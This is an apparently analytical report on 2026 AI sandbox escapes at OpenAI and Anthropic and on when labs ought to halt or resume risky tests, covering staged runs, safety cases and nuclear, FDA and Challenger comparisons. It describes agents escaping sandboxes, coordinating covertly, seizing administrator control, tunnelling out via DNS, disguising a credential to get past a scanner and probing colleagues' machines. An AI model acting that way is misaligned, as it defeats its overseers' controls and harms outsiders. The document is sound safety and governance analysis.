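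OpenAI requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it requires them whenever the model uses tools, including in employees' everyday work. OpenAI's strictest isolation rules apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

The two approaches leave different gaps. OpenAI's monitoring rule covers a biology test in which a highly capable model uses tools, but Anthropic's August rules cover only cyber tests. Anthropic's rules would require live monitoring for a hacking test of a model weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's would not. Anthropic's rules are more useful for planning a particular test because they set out what to check before it starts. OpenAI's are harder to avoid by describing a risky test as something else.

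Requiring monitoring also doesn't mean that all work is monitored. In October, OpenAI said it monitored every training run, test and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, but only most workloads for other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The rest may be work without tools, which the August rule didn't cover.

OpenAI has gone further in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend automatic pauses, attack exercises against every service a model could reach, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company, but all three measures would also suit a high-risk test. Both companies wrote their own rules and can change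 them. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, that would legally require monitoring during training and testing.

### A staged run

A lab can combine these controls by starting small and expanding only after a review. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it ran smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards while its largest planned run waited. For a hacking test of about 5,500 runs, the stages might look like this:

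| Stage | What the lab runs | What it reviews before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Checks that the sandbox is offline; the model looks for weaknesses under supervision | Any weakness found, and whether the repair works |
| First batch | 50 runs on solvable tasks with a normal time limit | Every transcript, read in full |
| Second batch | 500 runs on the same kinds of task, many at the same time | All monitor alerts, network logs, signs of contact between agents, and a random sample of unflagged runs |
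| Full test | 5,000 runs, with the hardest tasks and longest time limits last | Alerts as they arrive, with the means to stop everything |

In the preparation Anthropic's rules describe, the model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done offline with people watching closely, ideally inside a second sandbox in case the exercise itself fails.

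Each stage should add as few new risks as possible. If the lab increases the number of agents, the time limit and the difficulty at once, reviewers will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. The second batch mainly adds more agents, because an agent can find others only if they are present. Reviewers should also look for failed attempts to reach outside addresses, like those that preceded OpenAI's July restart.

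Suppose each run independently has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping the sandbox, and the reviews catch every escape. The lab has about a 40% chance of discovering an escape in the first batch and a 99.6% chance by the end of the second, so it would almost never go on to launch 5,000 agents in that sandbox. The reviews might add a week, but they don't weaken the measurement as long as the setup stays the same. If the lab changes the prompt or the tools between stages, it should not combine the scores.

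Staging is much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If one run in 10,000 escapes, the lab has about a 95% chance of completing the first two batches without an escape, and then a 39% chance of at least one in the full test. Two clean reviews are therefore no reason to relax monitoring for the last and largest stage.

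## Whether an earlier escape should stop the next test

After a containment failure, a lab can go ahead with the next test and make it safer with stricter controls. It can also stop testing, for a day or for months. There are four main answers to when it should stop, and OpenAI acted on three of them between June 27 and July 20, 2026.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is to repair the known fault and continue testing. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt its package service and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Most companies treat software the same way, because all complicated software has flaws and a lab that waited for a flawless sandbox would never test anything. Joshua Saxe, the former Meta specialist, comes close to this view. He called OpenAI's testing normal, but told Scientific American that the company should probably have found a way to "air gap" its test environment, or cut it off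 from every other network, though he did not know the details of the setup.

A lab can also let qualified staff judge each case. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an ExploitGym run need not stop, and Anthropic judges case by case when an outside tester wants internet access for a test. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. In May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which few definitions of a security incident would have covered. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't match the usual incident categories. Someone who knows the test can often tell whether an agent is doing its assignment or something else, and can weigh what would be lost by stopping.

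Fixed triggers, graded by severity, leave less of that decision to the responder. OpenAI announced in August that it was developing such a framework. It will cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls, with a set response for each level of severity. For training, OpenAI plans thresholds that separate problems it must contain at once from those it can correct later in the run or before the next one. Triggers let people decide how serious an event is before they know which test it will interrupt, so a responder who gets an alert at night only has to recognise the event.

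The strictest policy is to halt all tests of the same kind until the lab understands the cause. OpenAI came close to this after July 20. It blocked ExploitGym, did not automatically let even lower-risk cyber tests resume, and on July 25 stopped all training and use of IM1 and the models derived from it. A lab that doesn't know why containment failed can't know which of its other tests have the same weakness, and it may repair the wrong thing. OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 closed the route its agents had used, but the agents then found another. A quick restart also brings little benefit to the outsiders whom a second failure would harm.

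### The model OpenAI took offline

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI had already paused use of one model and resumed it based on evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model began to do things that its tests had not revealed.

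In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for submissions on GitHub, and the model got past its sandbox to submit there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the credential it was using, the model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

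OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. It then tested the model again, with the new safeguards on, in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention since.

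This is a sensible way to reopen a model, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI gives no figures for the replays and acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the model may have done something else the second time.

Some of the low-severity ratings also look too lenient. In one case, the model connected to its user's other live machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have based its ratings on the damage done, but what the model attempted is better evidence of what it might do next time.

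OpenAI does not say when it paused access to this model, but it wrote on July 20 that access had been back for several weeks. So it had almost certainly restored access before it restarted its cyber tests on July 7. By then the company had a procedure for handling a model that had got around its sandbox, but nothing in its account of July 5 to 7 suggests that anyone followed that procedure for the ExploitGym agents.

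### Anthropic's halt and restart

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, a day before it confirmed that Claude had reached the internet. It had begun searching its records that day because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it stopped the tests when it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Axios reported that the halt covered only cyber tests that could reach the internet, but Anthropic's own account is the better source for what it did.

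If the transcripts had turned out harmless, Anthropic would have lost perhaps a day or two of testing. But the halt did not extend to everyone testing its models, and AISI began its runs with Mythos 5 two days later.

Within 39 days of the halt, by August 31, internal and external cyber tests were both running again. Anthropic gives no restart dates and describes the internal pause as brief. Before restarting, it deployed the classifier that blocks escape attempts, moved high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and wrote its rules for outside testers. It had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said these pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Some environments were still off at the end of August, pending manual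 review or a better classifier.

Anthropic restarted its tests once it had stronger controls, while it was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. In September it had yet to find a single root cause, so waiting for full understanding would have kept its cyber tests off all that time. Restarting was reasonable because an open network fully explained how the models had reached the internet, and testers could check directly that the network was now closed. Anthropic could not yet explain why the models had attacked, but the new controls did not depend on the models behaving well.

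The company had used a different kind of halt in April, when its staff could no longer keep up with faults in its training environments. It froze all changes to them for about a month. It also flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and let each one back only after someone had fixed and recertified it, so repaired environments could return without waiting for the worst ones.

### What the US requires of its nuclear facilities

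The US Department of Energy has a rule for a very similar problem, 10 CFR 830.203, which covers contractors that run its nuclear facilities. Each facility has a documented safety analysis, which describes the hazards and the conditions and controls that keep it safe. The rule sets out what a contractor must do if that analysis may be wrong.

Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, a contractor that learns of a "potential inadequacy" must put or keep the facility in a safe condition until it has evaluated the situation. It must also notify the department, determine whether the problem raises an "unreviewed safety question," and promptly report the answer. Such a question exists if, for example, an accident could be more likely or more severe than the analysis assumed, or if a new type of accident has become possible. The contractor must submit its evaluation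 before lifting any restriction.

The Department of Energy's nonbinding *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) stresses that a potential inadequacy is enough to meet the threshold. A contractor should declare one without waiting to study how serious the problem is, and should answer the safety question within seven days. If the answer is yes, the contractor should normally complete its evaluation within 30 days and must get the department's approval for it. If the answer is no, the contractor still submits the evaluation but does not need approval.

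A facility can be in a safe condition and keep operating, perhaps under restrictions, if an evaluation shows that the affected equipment can still do its job. If the problem will last longer than about a month and there is a strong need to continue, the contractor can ask for temporary permission with extra safeguards and a defined end. The department advises against extending this permission beyond 12 months, and a contractor can't use it to start a new activity.

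The guide also gives a good defence of repairing a fault and continuing. If a part fails in a way that the safety analysis already covered, along with the consequences, the failure doesn't count as a potential inadequacy, and the contractor can restore the part and carry on. A lab could reasonably do the same when one barrier fails in a way the lab had planned for and a second barrier holds. OpenAI's compromised package service doesn't fit this exception, because there is no sign that the company's safeguards had accounted for agents taking control of it.

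The comparison with AI tests fails in several ways. A contractor must submit its evaluation to a department that can refuse approval, but a lab usually reviews its own evaluation. The rule also relies on a written analysis, and without one a lab has no agreed way to tell an expected failure from an alarming one. The case for stopping early is stronger for AI tests, because a lab that ends a test mostly loses time and data, whereas nuclear material stays dangerous after its building closes.

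The Department of Energy (2026) excluded this rule from a deregulatory rulemaking that attaches expiry dates to other regulations, because it is among the safety requirements behind the federal system of financial protection for nuclear accidents.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

Under 21 CFR 312.42, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. One ground is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the participants. Another is that the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The FDA can therefore stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

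During a hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. It should also take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The hold order identifies which studies it covers and why. A study can resume only after the sponsor corrects the deficiency or otherwise satisfies the FDA that the study can proceed, and the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may. The FDA has 30 days to answer a sponsor's complete response.

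This standard is more flexible than requiring a halt until the cause is clear, since a sponsor that can't explain why a drug harmed some participants might still satisfy the FDA with a lower dose or closer monitoring. But it is stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic applied in July, because the organisation that wants to resume doesn't decide whether it can.

One reason to stop an AI test on less evidence than a drug trial is that the companies and programmers AI agents attacked in 2026 had not agreed to take part, whereas people in a drug trial agree after hearing the risks. The old evidence may also be only a rough guide when an AI test resumes, because the lab may use a newer version of its model, while a drug's chemical composition stays the same.

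### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals should have closed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, starting with the second shuttle mission in 1981. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and NASA came to treat the damage as a tolerable risk.

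NASA did have a trigger. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, it imposed a launch constraint in the summer of 1985, after especially serious damage to a seal. The constraint required managers to resolve the problem before the next flight or formally waive the requirement, and they waived it for every later flight. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice.

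The commission also showed that studying only the failures can hide their cause. Among the flights with damaged seals, there was no obvious link between damage and temperature. The link appeared when the commission included the undamaged flights. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A lab that reads only the transcripts of failed runs may likewise miss what set them apart, so it should compare them with runs that stayed within bounds.

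Shuttles did not fly again until September 1988, after NASA had redesigned the joint with oversight from an independent panel. A lab would rarely need to wait that long, because it can start with a few agents and stop them, while NASA could not call back a shuttle once its boosters were burning. But a lab testing a fix has to consider that the model might search for another weakness, which was not a concern with NASA's rubber seals.

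AISI's open internet connection is a closer parallel than OpenAI's restart, because AISI was relying on its experience with earlier models. Runs with those models were weak evidence about Mythos 5, much as flights in warm weather were weak evidence about a launch in the cold.

### Would staff stop reporting problems?

If every report shuts down a colleague's experiment, employees may keep small problems to themselves. This objection is most serious for a halt on all tests, because a single report would then stop everyone's work on them. A lab needs those reports because employees can notice failures, as a team at OpenAI did when it noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in May.

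None of the published accounts of the 2026 incidents shows anyone hiding a problem to avoid a halt. Anthropic did find that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments, which left flawed environments in use too long. Anthropic does not say why, but faults were arriving faster than staff could deal with them, so the reviewers may have been overloaded.

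An automatic halt could be worthwhile even if it led to somewhat fewer reports. Suppose case-by-case judgement prevents further harm after 60% of reports, and an automatic halt does so after 90%. The automatic halt prevents more harm unless it reduces the number of reports by more than a third.

A lab can also make staff less reluctant to report problems. The Department of Energy tells its staff and contractors not to treat the evaluation of a potential inadequacy as a judgement that someone performed badly, although failing to evaluate one properly can count against a contractor. Narrow halts help because a report about one run stops only that run. If software raises most of the alerts, stopping a test depends less on an employee's willingness to interrupt a colleague.

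### What a lab fails to learn

A lab that halts a test doesn't learn what its model can do. OpenAI's existing tests, for example, missed dangerous behaviour in its long-horizon model, and the company discovered it only when the model was in use. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. A lab that permanently stopped all use of such a model would never find out what else its tests had missed.

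How much this ignorance matters depends on what the lab does with the model while testing is paused. If it stops using the model altogether, as OpenAI did with IM1, few people are exposed to the abilities it hasn't measured. If it pauses only the hacking test and lets employees keep using the model with internet access, the danger from those abilities remains.

A lab can also keep learning during a halt by reading old transcripts, replaying past cases and running small tests in an offline sandbox. The halted test may not have been very informative, since OpenAI's version of ExploitGym would have given full marks to agents that cheated. The objection is a good reason not to halt tests indefinitely, but a weak one against a halt of a few weeks.

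### Judgement under release pressure

The staff who judge each case work for companies that compete on release dates, and the person who knows a test best is often the one who wants its results. OpenAI's monitor for the long-horizon model has this weakness, because when it pauses a session, the user who set the task decides whether the alarm was false.

There is no public evidence that release pressure influenced OpenAI's decisions on June 27 or July 7. OpenAI never meant to release IM1, and habit could explain the June decision just as well. The evidence is much stronger for Challenger, because the commission found that NASA had been straining to keep up an ambitious flight schedule.

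Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reply that fixed triggers are open to the same pressure, because the lab chooses the thresholds and can ignore them when a launch is close. NASA's repeated waivers support this reply. But a waiver at least leaves a record that somebody can question, which an informal decision to carry on may not.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to make pausing the default when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. At OpenAI, responders still use their judgement, but the test is paused if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it has paged do not respond.

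### A graded rule

The following rule is this reference's own reasoning, not any lab's policy. Under it, a lab halts the tests that the event has called into question. If the environment had a fault, those are all the tests run in it, regardless of the model. If a model defeated a barrier or attacked outsiders, they are all the high-risk tests of that model, including those in other environments.

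| Event | What stops | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent tries to cross a limit, and a barrier meant for that purpose stops it | That run | A reviewer reads the transcript and confirms that the barrier held |
| A barrier is missing or fails, several agents attempt the same thing, or agents contact one another without permission | That kind of test, and every other test in the same environment, for all models | The lab finds the opening, confirms that it is closed and searches earlier runs for agents that used it |
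| A model defeats a working barrier or acts against outsiders | All tests of that model family with tools and reduced safeguards, including those run by outside testers | The lab also establishes from transcripts what the agents did, replays the situation offline under the new controls, and restarts in stages |

On the severity scale used earlier, a containment failure at level 1 or 2 stops one kind of test, and a failure at levels 3 to 5 stops testing of the model family. A blocked attempt falls below the scale. At levels 4 and 5, someone outside the lab should also review the evidence before testing resumes.

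A lab often has to look at both the environment and the model. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator control. Halting only IM1 would not have prevented this. Closing Irregular's faulty environment also did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking outsiders during AISI's test.

Wider halts cost more, so they need stronger evidence. Suppose a containment failure would cause $50 million of harm on average. Stopping one run at a cost of $200,000 is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a failure by more than 0.4 percentage points. Halting a whole model family at a cost of $10 million has to cut the chance by more than 20 percentage points. A single blocked attempt would rarely justify the wider halt, but a recent escape from a working sandbox could, especially if the lab is about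 to run thousands of copies of the model.

The lab has to explain how the agents got out before it reopens a test. It can reopen the test without fully explaining why they tried, since that may take years of research. Until it can explain why, it should choose controls on the assumption that the model will try again.

Staff should be free to halt more testing than the rule requires, but they should need a written waiver to halt less. The waiver should reach everyone responsible for the next test, because NASA's senior officials did not know how often their colleagues had waived the launch constraint. Each halt also needs a review date, or it may drag on because nobody is responsible for ending it. The Department of Energy's limits of seven days for a first answer and 30 days for a full evaluation are a reasonable start.

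A family-wide halt works only if the lab knows where every copy of the model is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with IM1's model family by July 23, but it later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

### June 27 and July 5 under the rule

On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that ExploitGym agents were leaving messages for one another and moving through the internal network. Under the graded rule, the unauthorised messages alone would have stopped ExploitGym for all models, along with every other test that used the package service. The on-call staff would not have needed to decide whether the agents were dangerous.

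Somebody would have had to examine the service and search earlier runs before the tests could reopen. If they had found the agents' administrator accounts, the halt would have extended to all high-risk tests of the models involved. The search might also have led investigators back to the messages from May.

In the compromise that OpenAI discovered on July 5, agents had defeated a working barrier, so the rule would have halted the whole model family. If GPT-5.6 Sol and IM1 had both taken part in the same tests, the halt would have had to cover both until someone established which models were responsible.

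OpenAI's repairs would have met only part of the standard for reopening. Its published account mentions neither a transcript review nor a supervised attempt to break out of the rebuilt service, and the company did not restart in stages. Under the rule, the tests would not have resumed on July 7.

It is less certain that a longer halt would have protected Hugging Face. A review might also have missed the flaw that agents used in July. A great many agents were running at once when they found it, and a small supervised exercise might have taken much longer to find it. Reviewers reading the June transcripts would have been more likely to discover the message board. If they had, they would have known to watch for agents working together.

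The halt could have delayed any decision about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on the hacking score, and on July 5 nobody could have said how long the delay would last.

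## The written case for running a test

Before a lab restarts a test after a containment failure, it has to work out how the agents got out and why its new controls will hold. If it writes this reasoning down, other people can check it before the test starts and find the faulty step if containment fails again. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a document of this kind, called a safety case.

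*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition fits a product better than a test, because testing a model is not deploying it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but its definitions of those two words do not mention testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to released models and some models used internally. A hacking test of a model that the lab never plans to release could fall outside both the 2024 paper and OpenAI's framework.

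### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a lab plans to run a new model 200 times on hacking tasks, with its filters off, in a sandbox with no internet connection.

The safety case has to start with a claim precise enough that it could turn out to be false. "The test is safe" is too vague. The lab might instead claim that there is less than a 1% chance that any agent in these 200 runs will act on an outside system before someone stops it. This claim covers only the model, tasks and sandbox used in those runs.

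The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim. Here, the lab estimates a 10% chance that an agent will get out during the test, and a 95% chance that its monitor and on-call staff would stop such an agent in time. The chance that an agent gets out and nobody stops it in time is therefore 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, which is below the limit.

Each step needs evidence. For the first, the lab checks that nothing inside the sandbox can reach an outside address, and has the model make 50 supervised attempts to break out, all of which fail. For the second, the lab stages 100 mock escapes at unannounced times, and the monitor and staff stop 95 of them in time.

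Fifty failed attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 6% per attempt. If the true rate is that high, the 10% estimate for the whole test holds only if fewer than about one agent in 110 makes a determined attempt, so the lab also needs evidence of how often the model makes one. Even if the drill succeeds 95 times in 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be 11%, which would put the final figure at 1.1%, over the limit.

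The lab also relies on assumptions that it does not prove for this test. It may assume that nobody will change the sandbox after the check, and that someone will be awake to answer an alert. The most important assumption is that whatever lets an agent out will not also disable the monitor. If half of all escapes also disabled the monitor, the chance of an unstopped escape would be about 5%, ten times the original figure.

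Finally, the lab lists the events that would make the case invalid, such as a new version of the model, a change to the network or unauthorised contact between agents. If one of them happens, the lab should stop relying on the case until someone has revised it, even if no harm has occurred. Some of these events happen often. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments, so a check from last month may no longer apply to the sandbox in use.

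### What happened on September 20

In September 2026 OpenAI found that one of its safety cases rested on a false assumption. The company had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to its incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

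The agent had to use a stored copy of the web to find information about the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried other search engines without success. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well agents find obscure information, and searched a stored copy of the benchmark for the answer.

The agent then tested its network connection. OpenAI's controls blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent reached it through a gap the company had left in its filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The agent sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were about getting wider access to the web.

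News reports disagree about when OpenAI's training pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, but Business Standard and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which both draw on OpenAI's incident report, give September 20. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that this was 11 days after the pause began, which supports the September 20 date. NDTV probably dropped the zero from "20."

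A reviewer was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes of the agent's first contact with the outside service. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and OpenAI reports confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The rule OpenAI had announced in August allowed 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

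The two assumptions that OpenAI quoted concern access and detection, and neither covers this delay. Detection protects outsiders only if someone then stops the run. If OpenAI had included stopping the run in its argument, it would have needed evidence for that step, and a single drill might have revealed that the automatic stop did not work.

The detection assumption was also only partly true. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the company's monitoring had rated some of these cases as less serious than it expected. When some agents failed to get the information they wanted, OpenAI took this as a sign that they had not got out of the sandbox, although their requests had gone to services outside it.

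### The pause and the restart

Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could see that the problem extended beyond one training run. Other work with its most capable models presumably relied on the same network restrictions. OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with those models, and would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again to look for other gaps.

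In July, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders treated the compromised package service as a software fault. OpenAI's account of that response doesn't mention any written assumption that the compromise contradicted.

The document does not deserve all the credit for OpenAI's decision to pause its work. By September OpenAI had already been through the Hugging Face intrusion, and state officials were investigating it. It might have paused after another escape regardless of what it had written beforehand. The written assumption also did not prevent the escape, because nobody had tested it thoroughly enough to find the gap.

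OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring used in its training already penalised this behaviour. The penalty was working as intended, but the model still looked for a way out.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI's services were set up. According to The Tribune, these weaknesses let the agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the agents got out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a covert way to communicate with one another.

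One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but that no new version had been released at the time. A lab could have installed every available update and still had the flaw.

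The Brotli flaw and the virtual machine escapes were separate from the DNS gap. If OpenAI had closed only that gap and restarted, as it did after repairing the package service in July, its agents could still have used the flaw and the escapes. This is good evidence for requiring an attack on the whole system before any restart.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses its agents had found and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should stop a repeat of the September escape. It then restarted training on October 1. In a conclusion quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that none of the escape routes it had found was both easy to use and invisible to its monitors. Routes that take more effort or are visible to the monitors could still exist.

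The restart therefore still depended on monitoring, where outside reviewers had found problems. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

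OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and gives them a large store of saved web pages instead. A blanket ban is easier to check than a rule about which sites a model may visit. OpenAI plans to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. If OpenAI writes the conditions down now, it will find it harder to relax them later when a researcher needs the connection.

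### OpenAI's guidelines

On September 29 OpenAI published initial guidelines in a post titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability. Days earlier, OpenAI had referred to "our safety case" for the September run. That safety case presumably fell short of the standard OpenAI was now describing.

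The AI commentator thezvi outlines the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. They include technical safeguards, approval by senior leaders, a complete account of the remaining risks, the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and an investigation after each incident. They also provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and write down the most likely reasons.

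The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but the July intrusion happened during testing. In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But OpenAI tests its models during the research stage, so under the process it describes, restarting a hacking test after a repair would not by itself require a review. A lab should therefore also require a review whenever a test resumes after a containment failure.

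### Why a convincing case can be wrong

The people who write a safety case usually want the activity to go ahead. They may look hard for evidence that a sandbox works and stop once they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it can affect honest people.

In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed its 14 crew members. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had already prepared a safety case for the fleet, but the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A lab with a long record of uneventful tests could easily make the same mistake.

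A pre-mortem helps because it asks people to look for reasons the claim is false. Outsiders can also help, since they have less at stake in the result. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

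- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to check, but some depend on others. If monitors cannot detect subversion, finding none in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none. All four claims are about the models, so even if they are true, a lab still has to show that its sandbox works.

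Another weakness is that a safety case usually deals with dangers one at a time, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines. In the September incident, for example, OpenAI had blocked direct requests to outside websites but had not fully controlled DNS.

A lab can reduce this problem by listing every connection it allows and blocking all others. OpenAI did something like this after September, when it restricted DNS requests to a short list of domains. However, an allowed connection can have flaws, as the package service did.

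A lab must also decide what counts as evidence against its case. thezvi argues that an attempt to cross a boundary should count as a misalignment incident even if a control blocks it or the model stops trying. That rule would have made it harder for OpenAI to dismiss alerts on the grounds that an agent had not found the answer it was looking for. It would also give labs many more incidents to review, so they would need to rank them by severity.

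Even a sound case leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a lab should run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would tolerate some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay for it. People could disagree in the same way about the 1% limit in the example above. No lab can honestly claim zero risk for a large test, but it should at least state its limit where the people who bear the risk can object to it.

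### The go/no-go record

A safety case may run to many pages, so the go/no-go record summarizes it for the person approving the test. This short, signed document states whether the test may run, on what grounds and under what conditions. The version proposed here has ten fields: the purpose of the test, the model and its safeguards, known failures, open causes, controls, remaining risk, dissent, the approver, stop conditions and an expiry date.

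The statement of purpose should name the decision that depends on the test result. If no decision depends on it, the test can usually wait. The list of known failures should cover both the model and related models, because models that share training may share behaviors. It should also include failures during training and everyday use, which the people running tests may never hear about. A separate list should give the open causes, the parts of those failures that nobody has explained yet, so that the lab doesn't assume it understands a failure because it has fixed it.

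Anyone who objects should write their own dissent entry, since the test's organiser may leave out the strongest point when summarising it. Stop conditions should be specific events, such as any contact between agents. The record should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a week for a high-risk test, or as soon as any event invalidates the safety case. Otherwise a lab may keep relying on an approval for a model or network that has since changed.

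Labs should write a record only for dangerous-capability tests with reduced safeguards. If every experiment required one, the records would soon become routine and nobody would read them. One record can cover a series of runs, as long as the setup stays the same.

### A record for July 7

The table fills in the record for OpenAI's July 7 restart of its cyber tests. It uses only what OpenAI's technical report indicates someone at the company knew by July 6. "Not reported" means the report doesn't give that information, though OpenAI may have it in unpublished documents.

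| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the models' maximum hacking ability, to help decide which safeguards they need |
| Model and safeguards | IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without production filters, standing instructions or automatic review of actions |
| Known failures | Late May: a team saw an agent using a message board, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. June 27: responders found ExploitGym agents using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. July 5: responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service |
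| Open causes | Not reported: why agents were contacting one another, how they had reached the internet in May, and what they had done with administrator control |
| Controls | Rebuilt package service; shared login removed from new research work; known route to administrator rights blocked; fewer kinds of request allowed |
| Remaining risk | Not reported |
| Dissent | Not reported |
| Approver | Not reported |
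| Stop conditions | Not reported |
| Expiry date | Not reported |

The known-failures field contains two reports of agents using a message board, made a month apart by different teams, and a third event involving the service that hosted the board. Anyone comparing this field with the controls would have noticed that OpenAI had chosen none of those controls to stop agents from communicating.

Removing the shared login happened to block the method agents had been using to leave messages. But the leaders of the response did not know about the messages, so they had no reason to check for other ways to leave them, and agents found one on July 8.

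The purpose field might also have prompted an approver to ask why IM1, which OpenAI never intended to release, had to go back into testing that week.

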